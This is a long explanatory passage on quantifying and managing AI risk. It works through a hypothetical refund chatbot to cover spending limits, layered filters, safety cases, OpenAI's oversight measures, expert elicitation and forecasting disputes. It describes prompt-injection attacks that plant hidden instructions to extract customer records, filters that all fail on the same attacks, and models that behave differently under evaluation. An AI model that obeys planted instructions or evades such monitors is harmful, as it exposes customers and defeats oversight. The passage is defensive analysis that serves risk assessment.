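The shop has plenty of data on ordinary refunds and can use it to set an alarm. If the assistant usually pays between 50 and 85 refunds a day, 200 by lunchtime is a reason to stop it and investigate. Gutfraind and Bier recommend reactive measures when they are cheap to build and people have time to step in. The shop may have time to cancel a refund before the bank transfer goes through, but it can't undo the disclosure once a customer has seen someone else's records.

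The checklist might cover whether anyone can open the stored transcripts without a password, and whether the assistant still has tools it no longer needs. Another formal strategy in the catalogue is the "checkride", in which an experienced co-pilot evaluates a new operator. At the shop, an experienced refund clerk could decide the first few hundred claims alongside a new version of the assistant and compare the results.

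Besides using random audits to make cheating unprofitable, the shop could plant a decoy, such as an invented customer's record, which there is no reason to open in any conversation. Anyone who copies the whole database will also copy that record and set off an alarm. The decoy would not detect a leak of just one real customer's record to the wrong person.

Gutfraind and Bier choose among the strategies by considering how valuable and complex the system is, how bad a failure would be, what resources the project has, and whether anyone might attack it. An internal reporting tool that only trained staff use and that cannot change data mostly needs ordinary good design, such as access controls and modules that fail safely. A more valuable or complex system may also justify staff training, an incident-response team, automatic anomaly detection and monitoring after release. If attackers are a concern,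 the builders add strategies designed to counter them. These considerations reduce the catalogue to a few dozen candidates. The refund assistant moves money, reads personal records and talks to strangers, so the shop would probably want at least one strategy from every class.

Gutfraind and Bier also give a language model the catalogue and a description of the project, and ask it to suggest strategies for each component. They report that most of the raw output is infeasible or too complex but includes some interesting ideas for an engineer to work with.

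The catalogue cannot replace the engineer's judgement, partly because some of its advice conflicts. It recommends both simple designs and several layers of defence. It also recommends both delegating authority to local agents and reducing the number of independent agents.

### One trial of the catalogue

*Sustainability-focused Generative AI Risk Mitigation Strategies* (Shi and Gutfraind, 2025) reviews all 111 risk mitigation strategies for an Amazon chatbot that answers employees' questions about sustainability from a store of documents. The project already used 34 of the strategies (31%), and another 17 (15%) were not in use but looked highly promising.

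Seventeen new ideas is a good result from reading a catalogue of strategies. But the trial measured only whether the strategies looked useful to people who worked on the chatbot, one of whom had compiled the catalogue. The evidence that the strategies improved the chatbot's answers comes from three example questions, with the answers colour-coded for quality. In one example, about recycled magnets, adding a knowledge base worked better than changing the chatbot's instructions.

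Some of the measures also have little to do with risk. For instance, the project held demonstrations to make the tool better known, under a strategy called "grow the funnel". Shi and Gutfraind say the catalogue works best alongside measurements of each strategy's effectiveness, and warn that one organisation's experience may not apply elsewhere. The trial did not examine security against attackers.

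### Limits that hold at any failure rate

Some of these measures limit the loss however often the system fails, which is the best argument for them. Suppose the shop normally pays 2,000 refunds a month, or about $2,700 a day. If a fault made the assistant pay $40 in every conversation, it would pay out about $67,000 a day, or $670,000 if the fault also turned $40 into $400. With the daily limit, the shop would pay out at most $5,000 a day in either case. The managers can choose the limit from their sales figures without estimating how likely the fault is.

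The payment service has to enforce the limit. If the limit were only an instruction to the model, the fault that made the assistant overpay might also make it ignore the instruction.

Even a well-enforced limit can let wrong refunds through and delay genuine ones. On an ordinary day, $2,300 of extra wrong refunds would fit under it, which could add up to $840,000 a year if nobody checked the accounts. In the week after Christmas, genuine refunds might exceed the limit, and customers would have to wait.

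Designing a system to fail safely can also make sense without a failure rate. Engineers could design the shop's system to withhold a reply and pass the conversation to a person whenever the output filter times out. This change is inexpensive, so the shop doesn't need to know how often timeouts happen. But it works only because handing the conversation to a person is safe. An automatic insulin system can't just stop, because the patient may be harmed without insulin.

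Designers can also set a rule for the structure of the system. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. An engineer can check a rule like this with a fault tree. A similar rule for disclosures would require the shop to fix all three single points of failure in its tree.

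Probability is hard to ignore when a measure is expensive. The precautionary principle, as defined in the catalogue, means investing to prevent the worst outcome regardless of its probability. A shop that followed this strictly would buy the $200,000 safeguard against disclosures, then the next safeguard, and finally switch the assistant off, because a disclosure is possible as long as the assistant runs. Few managers would go that far, so most still have to judge how likely a disclosure is.

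### Layers that fail together

Defence in depth means using several safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. Suppose the shop has three filters against attacks that try to extract customer records, and each misses 10% of them. If the filters fail independently, the share of attacks that get past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that 5% of attacks defeat all three filters, perhaps because they use a language that none of the filters handles well. Each filter still misses 10% overall, so it must miss about 5.3% of the other attacks. If those misses are independent, the share that gets through is

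0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501, or 5%

This is fifty times as many. Adding a fourth filter with the same weakness would hardly help:

| Out of 10,000 attacks | Filters independent | 5% of attacks defeat every filter |
|---|---|---|
| Get past one filter | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Get past three filters | 10 | 501 |
| Get past four filters | 1 | 500 |

Testing each filter separately cannot distinguish the two cases, because each filter misses 10% of attacks in both. The shop would have to run the same attacks against all three filters and count how many get past all of them. With 1,000 test attacks, it should expect about one to get through if the filters are independent and about 50 if they share the weakness. This is much easier than measuring a failure rate of one in a million.

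But the result applies only to the attacks tested. Once attackers find a wording that defeats every filter, they can share it. If half of all attacks then used it, half would get through.

Gutfraind and Bier suggest using different kinds of filters. Three language models checking the same reply for leaked data may well miss the same leaks, so the shop could replace one with a short program that checks whose record is in the reply. The login fault showed that the program must get the customer's identity from a different source than the assistant does, so the shop might text a code to the phone number on the record. If this check stopped half of the attacks that get past the other filters, about 250 would get through instead of about 500.

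### What extra layers cost

Filters also block honest customers. If each of the three filters wrongly blocks 2% of ordinary conversations, independently of the others, together they block 5.9%, or about 2,900 conversations a month. Reviewing these at five minutes each would take staff about 245 hours, roughly one and a half full-time jobs. Independence therefore reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms. Tired reviewers may also approve claims too quickly and let more wrong refunds through.

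A safeguard can also create a new hazard. The shop may need to keep transcripts for longer to investigate alarms, and its fault tree includes publicly accessible transcripts as one route to disclosure. Gutfraind and Bier acknowledge that overlapping safety systems add cost and complexity and can introduce new kinds of failure, as happened in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. They say engineers address this by building a series of prototypes and refining the safeguards until they complement each other with less overlap. This takes time, and a supplier may replace the model before the shop has finished.

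### How nuclear regulators treat software

Nuclear regulators faced a similar problem when plants began replacing analogue controls with digital ones. A reactor protection system usually has several channels, so that it still works if one breaks. If all the channels run the same software, a single design fault can disable them all at once. Specialists had no agreed way to calculate the probability of such a fault.

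In 1993 the NRC's commissioners adopted a policy that required applicants to assume a shared fault disabled the digital system during each accident in the plant's safety analysis, and to work out what would happen. Applicants didn't have to estimate the probability of the fault. If the fault could disable a safety function, the plant needed a different means of protection that was unlikely to fail for the same reason. The control room also needed independent displays and controls so that operators could start critical safety functions by hand.

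The commissioners broadened the policy in 2023. Applicants may now consider how much a shared fault would add to the plant's overall risk, and they may rely on measures other than diversity if they can justify them. The commissioners still expect independent manual controls.

Applicants can take this newer route without a failure rate for the software. Suppose the accident in which the plant needs the software happens once in a million years. Even if the software failed every time, the accident and the software failure would occur together at most once in a million years. As with the refund limit, the analyst replaces an unknown number with its worst possible value and checks whether the result is acceptable.

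The shop could do the same by assuming that the assistant, the login system and every filter fail together, and asking what would still protect its customers. One safeguard might be a database rule that limits releases to 200 records an hour. The shop could also keep an ordinary web form so that customers can claim refunds while the assistant is off.

The precedent is weaker for general-purpose AI because there is no definite list of accidents for a safety analysis to cover, as there is for a reactor. A reactor's digital controls can also have a simpler backup, but there may be no simpler system that can do everything a general-purpose model does. In that case, the only backup is to switch the model off.

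### Arguing that the measures are enough

After choosing its measures, the shop still needs a reason to believe they are enough. It can set out that reason in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Industries such as nuclear energy, aviation and railways already use safety cases.

Bloomfield, Fletcher, Khlaaf and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems that use machine learning. Their method uses claims, arguments and evidence. A claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to check, so the writer divides it into narrower claims until evidence can directly support or refute each one. The writer also gives arguments to explain why the evidence is enough to support a claim, and why the narrower claims together support the broader one.

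One small part of the shop's safety case might look like this:

```
Claim: the assistant cannot pay out more than $5,000 in a day
├─ Argument: every refund goes through the payment service,
│            which stops at $5,000
├─ Evidence: engineers read the code; the service refused
│            all 500 test orders above the limit
└─ Doubts
   ├─ staff lifted the limit twice last month to clear a backlog
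   └─ the tests used a copy of the payment service
```

Bloomfield and colleagues call such doubts "defeaters" and distinguish two kinds. The backlog is a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the claim is false. Testing on a copy is an undercutting defeater, which makes the evidence less convincing even if the claim is true. The shop could answer the first by changing who can lift the limit, and the second by repeating the tests on the live service. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest writing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim.

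A safety case can include measured rates where they exist, such as the shop's 50 wrong refunds a month. Combining the remaining doubts into an overall level of confidence is harder, and Bloomfield and colleagues call it a research topic. In many situations, assessors address the doubts until they judge that no significant ones remain.

### A safety case for cyberattacks

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how a developer could argue that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks because it lacks the necessary skills. The argument has three steps:

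1. Identify the easiest ways the model could contribute to an attack. For example, it might help someone without technical skills to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice.
2. Choose test tasks that represent those skills, such as "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text.
3. Test the model on those tasks, by itself or with human users, and show that it does not raise an attacker to the next level of skill.

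Each step depends on assumptions that the developer must defend. If the exercises don't resemble real attacks, a model's failure on them proves little. The first step also assumes that a model unable to help with the easiest attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. Language models can fail at easy tasks and succeed at difficult ones, so this assumption is less reasonable for them than for people.

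Developers cannot choose test tasks for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. For these attacks, Goemans and colleagues ask for evidence that the developer monitors how people use the model, will revise the safety case if a new threat appears, and can respond effectively.

They state the overall goal in words, as "no unacceptable cyber risk", because they think nobody can yet reliably check whether an advanced AI model meets a numerical risk threshold. They also think that linking test scores to such a threshold would suggest more rigour than the methods have. They accept that this wording leaves a lot of room for interpretation, but consider it the most honest choice for now.

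This choice makes it hard to add risks together. A regulator can add ten independent risks of one in 1,000 a year to get about one in 100 and compare that with a limit, but can't calculate a total for ten risks that are each rated only as "acceptable". The template therefore needs a separate claim that the combined risks are still acceptable. Goemans and colleagues expect developers to rely largely on outside assessors, including governments, to support that claim.

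The argument from inability has also become harder to make since 2024. It would be hard to make for Mythos 5, given what the model did during UK AISI's hacking exercise. Goemans and colleagues mention two alternatives. A developer can argue from control, meaning that safeguards prevent the model from doing harm, or from trustworthiness, meaning that the model could do harm but consistently behaves well.

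### OpenAI's use of safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should prepare structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) run on their most advanced models. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

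卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how OpenAI reviews the safety case for a training run. The case covers how OpenAI trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. Another member of the team then looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk separately and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders review the case, and each of them can veto the run. OpenAI is also supposed to have a plan ready for pausing the affected runs if someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw.

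Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out four layers of protection: alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. A model must pass a safety review before employees can use it for ordinary work, and another before its public release. According to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring during research, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Once employees use the model in their work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so OpenAI relies more on alignment.

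In Goemans and colleagues' terms, the argument comes to rely less on control and more on the model's trustworthiness, just as the model gains more opportunities to do harm. OpenAI tests the model's alignment before this change, but evaluation awareness can make such tests less reliable.

One of OpenAI's measures, which resembles the refund limit, is a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It works through the infrastructure that runs the model, so researchers don't have to build it into each program. If the central system goes down, the model's output stops too. The 35-second limit applies however often models misbehave, but it starts only when someone gives the order, so it doesn't restrict how long misbehaviour can go unnoticed.

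### Who checks the argument

Critics of safety cases worry that people who want to operate a system will collect evidence in its favour and overlook the rest. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft type had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the case had missed key dangers, and that many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

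*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues for safety cases because writing out the reasoning tests a risk assessment and helps both developers and outsiders find its weaknesses. This helps only if someone is willing to look for them. OpenAI's dissenting reports give one person that job, but the author is a colleague of the people who want to train the model, and the reviewers with vetoes are the company's own leaders. OpenAI has also begun to bring in outsiders. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as independent evaluators of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

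Outside assessors can find an overlooked hazard or a poor test, but they may still disagree with the developer about how much risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues find that emerging safety practices for the most advanced AI often depart from established risk management or may undermine it. They also find no stable scientific consensus to settle such disputes.

The refund shop could write a fairly convincing safety case for refunds, because it can count the wrong refunds and limit how much the assistant pays out. A safety case for disclosures would be harder to write. A limit of 200 records an hour would prevent the loss of the whole database, but the shop expects even one misdirected record to cost $500,000. The shop would therefore have to argue that disclosures are rare enough to accept, and someone would have to judge how rare they are.

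## Probabilities built from expert judgement

If the managers ask an expert how rare disclosures are, the expert could answer with a word or a number. Paté-Cornell argues for a number, even without statistics to base it on. AI researchers have begun to develop detailed procedures for producing such numbers.

### The argument for numbers without statistics

Paté-Cornell starts from the need to compare risks. An organisation with a limited safety budget has to decide where spending will reduce risk the most, and the shop's managers can't decide that if they know only that disclosures and wrong refunds are both "serious". With numbers, they can also estimate how much risk another $10,000 of testing would remove, and spend the money elsewhere if that would remove more.

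Some decisions, such as buying the $20,000 safeguard or setting the daily refund limit, don't need this comparison. Paté-Cornell accepts that qualitative judgement is enough when the right response is obvious, and that it may be unavoidable in an emergency. Using numbers can also produce a ranking that the evidence doesn't support. If one failure is estimated to happen between 0.1 and 10 times a year and another between 0.5 and 5 times, the ranges overlap too much to tell which is more frequent, whatever the best guesses are.

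She considers it even more important that qualitative analysis generally leaves out dependencies between failures. Her example is a "perfect storm", in which three storms converge and do far more damage than they would one after another. An analyst who rated each storm separately would miss this. To multiply probabilities correctly, an analyst has to estimate each dependency.

But engineers can find dependencies without numbers, as the shop's analyst did with the login fault, and can overlook them in a numerical model. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect dependencies. Numbers have the advantage of showing how much a known dependency matters. At the shop, including the login fault raised the estimated rate of disclosures sevenfold.

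Like Kaplan and Garrick, Paté-Cornell accepts probabilities as degrees of belief. A country's stable past may be a poor guide to its risk of revolution, but an analyst who understands the causes of revolutions can still estimate that risk. The rules of probability then keep the analyst's beliefs consistent with one another.

Consistent beliefs can still be wrong. One manager could put the chance of a disclosure this year at 1% and another at 90% without either breaking a rule of probability. The rules also don't determine which of the managers' earlier weightings was right, the one that gave an expected cost of $1.85 million a year or the one that gave $680,000.

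Everything therefore depends on the evidence behind the beliefs. Paté-Cornell lists five kinds, and each is harder to use for AI:

| Evidence | Paté-Cornell's example | Difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Records of the system itself | Flight data in civil aviation | An update can change the system's behaviour |
| Records of similar systems | Submarine reactors, for the first nuclear power plants | There is no accepted measure of how similar two models are |
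| Tests | Shaking a model building to simulate an earthquake | A model may behave differently when it suspects a test |
| Models of how failures happen | Accident sequences in a nuclear plant | Developers can't fully explain how a model reaches its outputs |
| Expert opinion | Several doctors assessing one patient | Few people know both AI and the field in which the harm would occur |

She recommends using experts mainly for the parts of an analysis where they have real experience. She also counts near misses as evidence. Before the 2010 BP oil disaster in the Gulf of Mexico, several near misses occurred at the well, but the crew hoped that a catastrophe would not happen while they were on duty. A shop that logged every wrong record its filter blocked would have evidence about disclosures before the first one occurred.

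### From a scenario to an annual loss

Murray and colleagues combine most of these kinds of evidence in a method for estimating how much harm people could do with the help of AI. It has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. Analysts list types of attacker, target and attack, then select a few combinations that are realistic and represent the rest.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success at each step of an attack, and the harm a successful attack causes.
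3. Estimate all of these for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. This is the baseline.
4. Choose an indicator of AI ability for each number, usually a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how each number would change if attackers had a model that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given level of difficulty.
6. Fit a probability distribution to each answer, and combine the distributions by simulation.

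The first two steps involve judgement about how much detail to include. In cybersecurity, the lists of attackers, targets and attacks gave 560 combinations, far too many to model. Splitting an attack into smaller steps makes each question easier to answer and shows where a defence would help most. But an expert who estimates the overall chance of breaking into a network can allow for methods that a detailed list would omit. If experts estimate the smaller steps separately, they may have different methods in mind, and the combined result may not describe any real attack.

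Analysts estimate the baseline from historical frequencies and case studies, which a specialist then reviews. To test whether a reviewer was paying attention, Murray and colleagues falsified three of twelve probabilities and the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three, which shows that one specialist could spot planted errors, but not that the other nine probabilities were right.

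In the fifth step, each expert gives four answers to every question: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the two extremes. Experts tend to be less overconfident when they choose their own confidence level than when they must give a range for a fixed one, such as 90%. They answer alone, discuss their reasons as a group, and then answer alone again. This is a form of expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from people with relevant knowledge.

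Suppose the shop wants to know how often outsiders will steal customer records by planting a document with hidden instructions. An expert's best guess is that ten people a year would try, with five as the lowest possible number and 45 as the highest. For quantities like this, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6 = (5 + 40 + 45) / 6 = 15

The mean is higher than the best guess because the true number could be far above ten but not far below it. (In the full method, a computer chooses the two end points to fit the expert's stated confidence.) If each attacker tries twice, 5% of attempts get the document into the knowledge base and the assistant obeys it 30% of the time, the expected number of disclosures is

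15 × 2 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.45 a year

At $500,000 each, these would cost $225,000 a year. An analyst who used the best guess of ten attackers instead of the mean would estimate $150,000.

The simulation repeats this calculation many times. Each time, it picks an expert, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's distributions, and calculates the expected annual loss. The results show how probable it is that the expected annual loss exceeds any given amount. Using one expert's answers throughout each calculation preserves disagreements that averaging would hide.

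The spread of results reflects the experts' uncertainty about averages, not the difference between good and bad years. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the total when a few enormous events cause most of the harm. They recommend modelling such events separately.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, and counts only economic harm. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached took part, and they assessed only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert had to give up to 50 sets of answers per round for that scenario, because it involved estimating ten numbers at five levels of AI ability.

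A language model, prompted to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists, also produced estimates for all nine scenarios. A human expert checked these for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. They were higher still with a future model able to solve all the benchmark tasks. Depending on the scenario, the increase came mainly from more attackers, a higher chance of success or more damage per attack, but never mainly from more attempts by each attacker.

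The other two scenarios, ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by states, seemed to become less dangerous with the AI of October 2025. This was partly because the language model predicted that AI tools would mislead or slow down the attackers, and partly because it often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which affected the calculated averages. In the shop's example, changing the range from 5–45 attackers to 8–12 would cut the mean from 15 to 10, even though the best guess stayed at ten. Expected losses can therefore fall because the estimator is more confident, even if AI has no effect on the attackers.

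For the one scenario that both groups assessed, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the language model's. If the language model underestimated the risk here, its estimates for the other eight scenarios may also be too low.

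The benchmarks are another weak point because both test technical hacking skills but not the ability to write a persuasive message. Persuasion matters most in the amateur phishing scenario, which showed the largest increase with the AI of October 2025.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that other experts could see which estimates to dispute. A critic who thinks AI will attract twice as many attackers can change that estimate and recalculate the loss, which is impossible when a risk is rated only as "high".

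### Causes that several steps share

Most current models of AI risk treat their parameters as independent. Jackson and colleagues, whose report on open problems in AI risk modelling draws on a workshop of 22 experts, consider this assumption rarely justified. An AI model that is good at one part of an attack is likely to be good at the others. Checking every pair of parameters for dependence takes a lot of work, because n parameters form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Five parameters form 10 pairs, and ten form 45.

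As with the shop's three filters, ignoring a shared cause can change the answer greatly. Suppose an attack has five steps and each succeeds half the time on average. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds with probability

0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03, or 3%

Now suppose that success depends on the attacker's AI model, which is equally likely to be good or bad at hacking. With a good model, each step succeeds 90% of the time, and with a bad one, 10%. Each step still succeeds half the time on average, but the probability for the whole attack is

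0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.30, or 30%

A Bayesian network can include shared causes like this. It is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to whatever it affects, and a table for each item of its probability under every combination of its causes. In the example, arrows would run from the model's hacking ability to all five steps. If a test showed that the model was good at hacking, the analyst could enter that result, and the probability of a successful attack would rise from 30% to 59%.

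The nine cyberattack models are networks of this kind. The probability of each step depends on the benchmark score. Experts estimate this probability assuming that the previous step succeeded, so the models include part of the dependence between steps. They do not link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although an easier crime would probably attract more criminals.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, also use Bayesian networks, but to assess whether a threat has crossed a level of risk that should trigger a response, such as an audit or a pause in releasing a model. Their network therefore represents the conditions that jointly determine the level of risk, including the strength of defences, instead of following one attack from start to finish. They use phishing as a case study. Murray and colleagues' scenarios are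 better suited to finding the step where a defence would help most.

Bayesian networks quickly become hard to fill in as the number of causes per item grows. If an item has three yes-or-no causes, someone has to supply its probability for each of eight combinations. With ten causes, there are 1,024 combinations. The arrows in a standard Bayesian network also cannot form a loop, so the network cannot directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

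The workshop's participants doubted that extra detail was worthwhile when the data were so poor, because a complicated model can give a false sense of accuracy. They expected to need several models with different assumptions. If two models give different estimates of the total loss but both show one safeguard reducing it more than another, a decision-maker can still choose between the safeguards.

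### Borrowing data from similar cases

Analysts can rely less on opinion by borrowing data from a similar phenomenon and using its frequencies or losses as a "lookalike" distribution. For example, a shop could estimate how often it will disclose customers' records from how often similar shops do.

Suppose shops with human agents recorded 200 disclosures over a combined 1,000 years of operation, while shops with chatbots recorded 30 over a combined total of only 20 years.

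| Comparison | Disclosures | Years of operation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops with human agents | 200 | 1,000 | 0.2 a year |
| Shops with chatbots | 30 | 20 | 1.5 a year |

The $200,000 safeguard is worth buying only if disclosures happen more than 0.8 times a year, so the decision depends on which of the two rates the managers use. Both rates are frequencies, but the managers have to judge which one applies to them. The data from human agents are more precise, but the chatbots are more like the shop's own assistant. If most of the 30 disclosures came from one badly configured chatbot, the chatbot rate would also be a poor guide.

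Data borrowed from other kinds of incidents may be more useful for estimating the size of losses than their frequency. If a shop's chatbot reveals a customer's address and card details to a stranger, notifying and compensating the customer probably costs about as much as it would if a clerk had made the mistake. The shop could take the distribution of costs from ordinary data leaks and ask experts to estimate only how often the chatbot will cause one.

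Analysts need judgement even when they have a long record. Paté-Cornell describes an analysis of Japanese earthquakes, published after the 2011 tsunami, that used data going back to the year 840. Earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more appeared to have become more frequent, so the estimated risk depended on whether the analyst assumed a constant or rising rate.

### Pricing disasters that have not happened

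Borrowed data can't help with a disaster unlike any on record. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible disasters into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined. Analysts who rely on history tend to assume that the worst event so far is the worst possible, a mistake Nassim Taleb named the Lucretius problem.

The proposed remedy is to write more disaster scenarios and have specialists estimate how likely each one is and how much it would cost. One team writes a detailed scenario, and a separate group of insurance underwriters makes the estimates. The team publishes both, then writes another scenario, so that over time fewer disasters remain unimagined.

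Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes that the US federal government run an exercise from terrorism insurance for the most severe AI risks. In 2024, a federal programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive material in Atlanta. The scenario gave an exact place and time so that insurers could work out which of their customers would be affected.

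The Atlanta exercise is a precedent for only part of this proposal, because insurers mainly estimated the loss if the attack happened, not its probability, and an insurance price requires both. If a disaster would cost $1 billion and its probability is between one in 1,000 and one in ten a year, the expected loss is between $1 million and $100 million a year. An estimate of the loss alone is still useful to a government that wants to know whether insurers could pay the claims.

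Detailed stories also make probabilities harder to judge. Every added detail makes a story less likely to come true exactly as written, yet psychologists have found that people often judge a detailed story more probable than a general event that includes it. Underwriters would therefore have to estimate the probability of a whole class of similar disasters, as Paté-Cornell recommends. Keeping the writers separate from the underwriters may help, since underwriters are less likely to become attached to stories they didn't write.

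Carpenter and colleagues support the separation with a mathematical model rather than a trial. The model assumes that nobody forgets a disaster they have imagined and that each written scenario contains all the information the underwriters need. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their procedure can't eliminate uncertainty about disasters nobody has imagined.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers appear ready to exclude some or all uses of AI from many business policies because they find the risks too broad, diverse and obscure to price correctly. Carpenter notes that some critics also point to cyber insurance, which is still immature after two decades. These are reasons to doubt the probabilities that underwriters would supply, but they are weaker objections to asking for estimates at all, because insurers can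 estimate a loss without offering to cover it.

### How accurate the experts are

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Nobody can check this directly for AI catastrophes, since none has happened. Researchers can instead check whether experts agree with one another and how well they forecast related events.

In 2022, the US-based Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) about threats to humanity. The table gives each group's median answer and a figure Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave in 2025.

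| Who | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | AI causes the deaths of at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters | The same | 2100 | 2.1% |
| AI experts | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters | The same | 2100 | 0.4% |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |

Amodei's 25% estimate that things go really badly is about eight times the AI experts' figure for extinction, but the two describe different events. A permanent dictatorship might count as going really badly even if nobody died. Part of the spread in published estimates of this kind comes from unclear questions, and would disappear if everyone defined the event and the deadline.

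The remaining differences between the estimates reflect real disagreement. The AI experts and superforecasters answered identical questions, but their median probabilities differed by a factor of about six for a catastrophe and eight for extinction. They had months to exchange arguments, and few changed their minds.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This result alone is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because events with a probability of 8.6% should happen about one time in twelve, but both groups also underestimated progress on several AI benchmarks. Their estimates of catastrophe may therefore be too low if they assumed slow progress, although faster progress could also bring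 better defences.

An expert whose answer is far from everyone else's has some reason to be less certain and to give a wider range. In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert followed this pattern, using a correlation where 1 would be perfect. The nine experts' scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some hardly adjusted their ranges. One expert gave a figure for attacks with AI that was a third of the baseline without AI. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

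A language model can produce thousands of estimates quickly, and the workshop's participants were keen to learn whether these could replace some human estimates. Jackson and colleagues cite research in which language models' estimates were biased towards well-documented subjects and varied from one model to another. The approach is also circular, since analysts would be relying on AI models to estimate the danger of similar models. A model might adjust its answers if it detected the purpose of the questions.

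### The dispute over false precision

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to governments basing policy on such probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to estimate a probability: from the frequency of similar past events, as insurers do; from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroid strikes; and from personal judgement. They argue that only personal judgement is available for human extinction by AI, because no past event is similar enough and there is no well-tested theory of AI. In their view, a government needs a better justification than this when it restricts what people may do.

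They also argue that nobody can measure a forecaster's skill on events this rare. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance each year and another gives it 0.01%. Ten years without a disaster would have a probability of about 90% if the first were right and 99.9% if the second were. Those ten years would therefore provide little evidence for either estimate over the other, even though they differ by a factor of 100. A good record on elections or oil prices doesn't establish that a forecaster can predict rare disasters, because those questions are much less unusual.

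Defenders of numerical estimates reply that replacing a number with a word hides the uncertainty without reducing it. Murray and colleagues add that numbers are easier to prove wrong than words such as "significantly". If a model predicts that AI will increase the damage from cyberattacks tenfold and the damage stays the same, some part of the model is wrong. Analysts can avoid false precision by giving ranges or order-of-magnitude bands.

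This reply is convincing for events as common as cyberattacks, although the test is imperfect even there. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that crime is changing at the same time as AI improves, which makes it hard to attribute a rise in attacks to a particular level of AI ability. The reply doesn't work for extinction, because no result could correct the estimate in time to be useful.

The workshop's participants faced the same difficulty with catastrophic risks in general. Engineers normally validate a risk model by comparing its predictions with what happened, but models of catastrophic risk are meant to prevent the events that would validate them. Databases of past incidents are a poor substitute because damage estimates vary widely between sources.

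A model covers only the scenarios chosen for it, so workshop participants thought that many current methods may in effect give a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound can help a company decide which of the modelled attacks to defend against first, but it can't show that the total risk is below a safety limit, because the missing scenarios might raise the total above that limit.

Jackson and colleagues suggest several partial checks. Analysts can vary each assumption to see whether it changes the result, and concentrate on those that do. They can record the evidence for every assumption and revise the risk model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI model, instead of waiting for an annual review. They can also test individual steps by experiment. In an uplift study, for instance, researchers give only some novices access to an AI model and compare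 how well the two groups do on a task. If analysts publish their prediction beforehand, the study can show that it was wrong.

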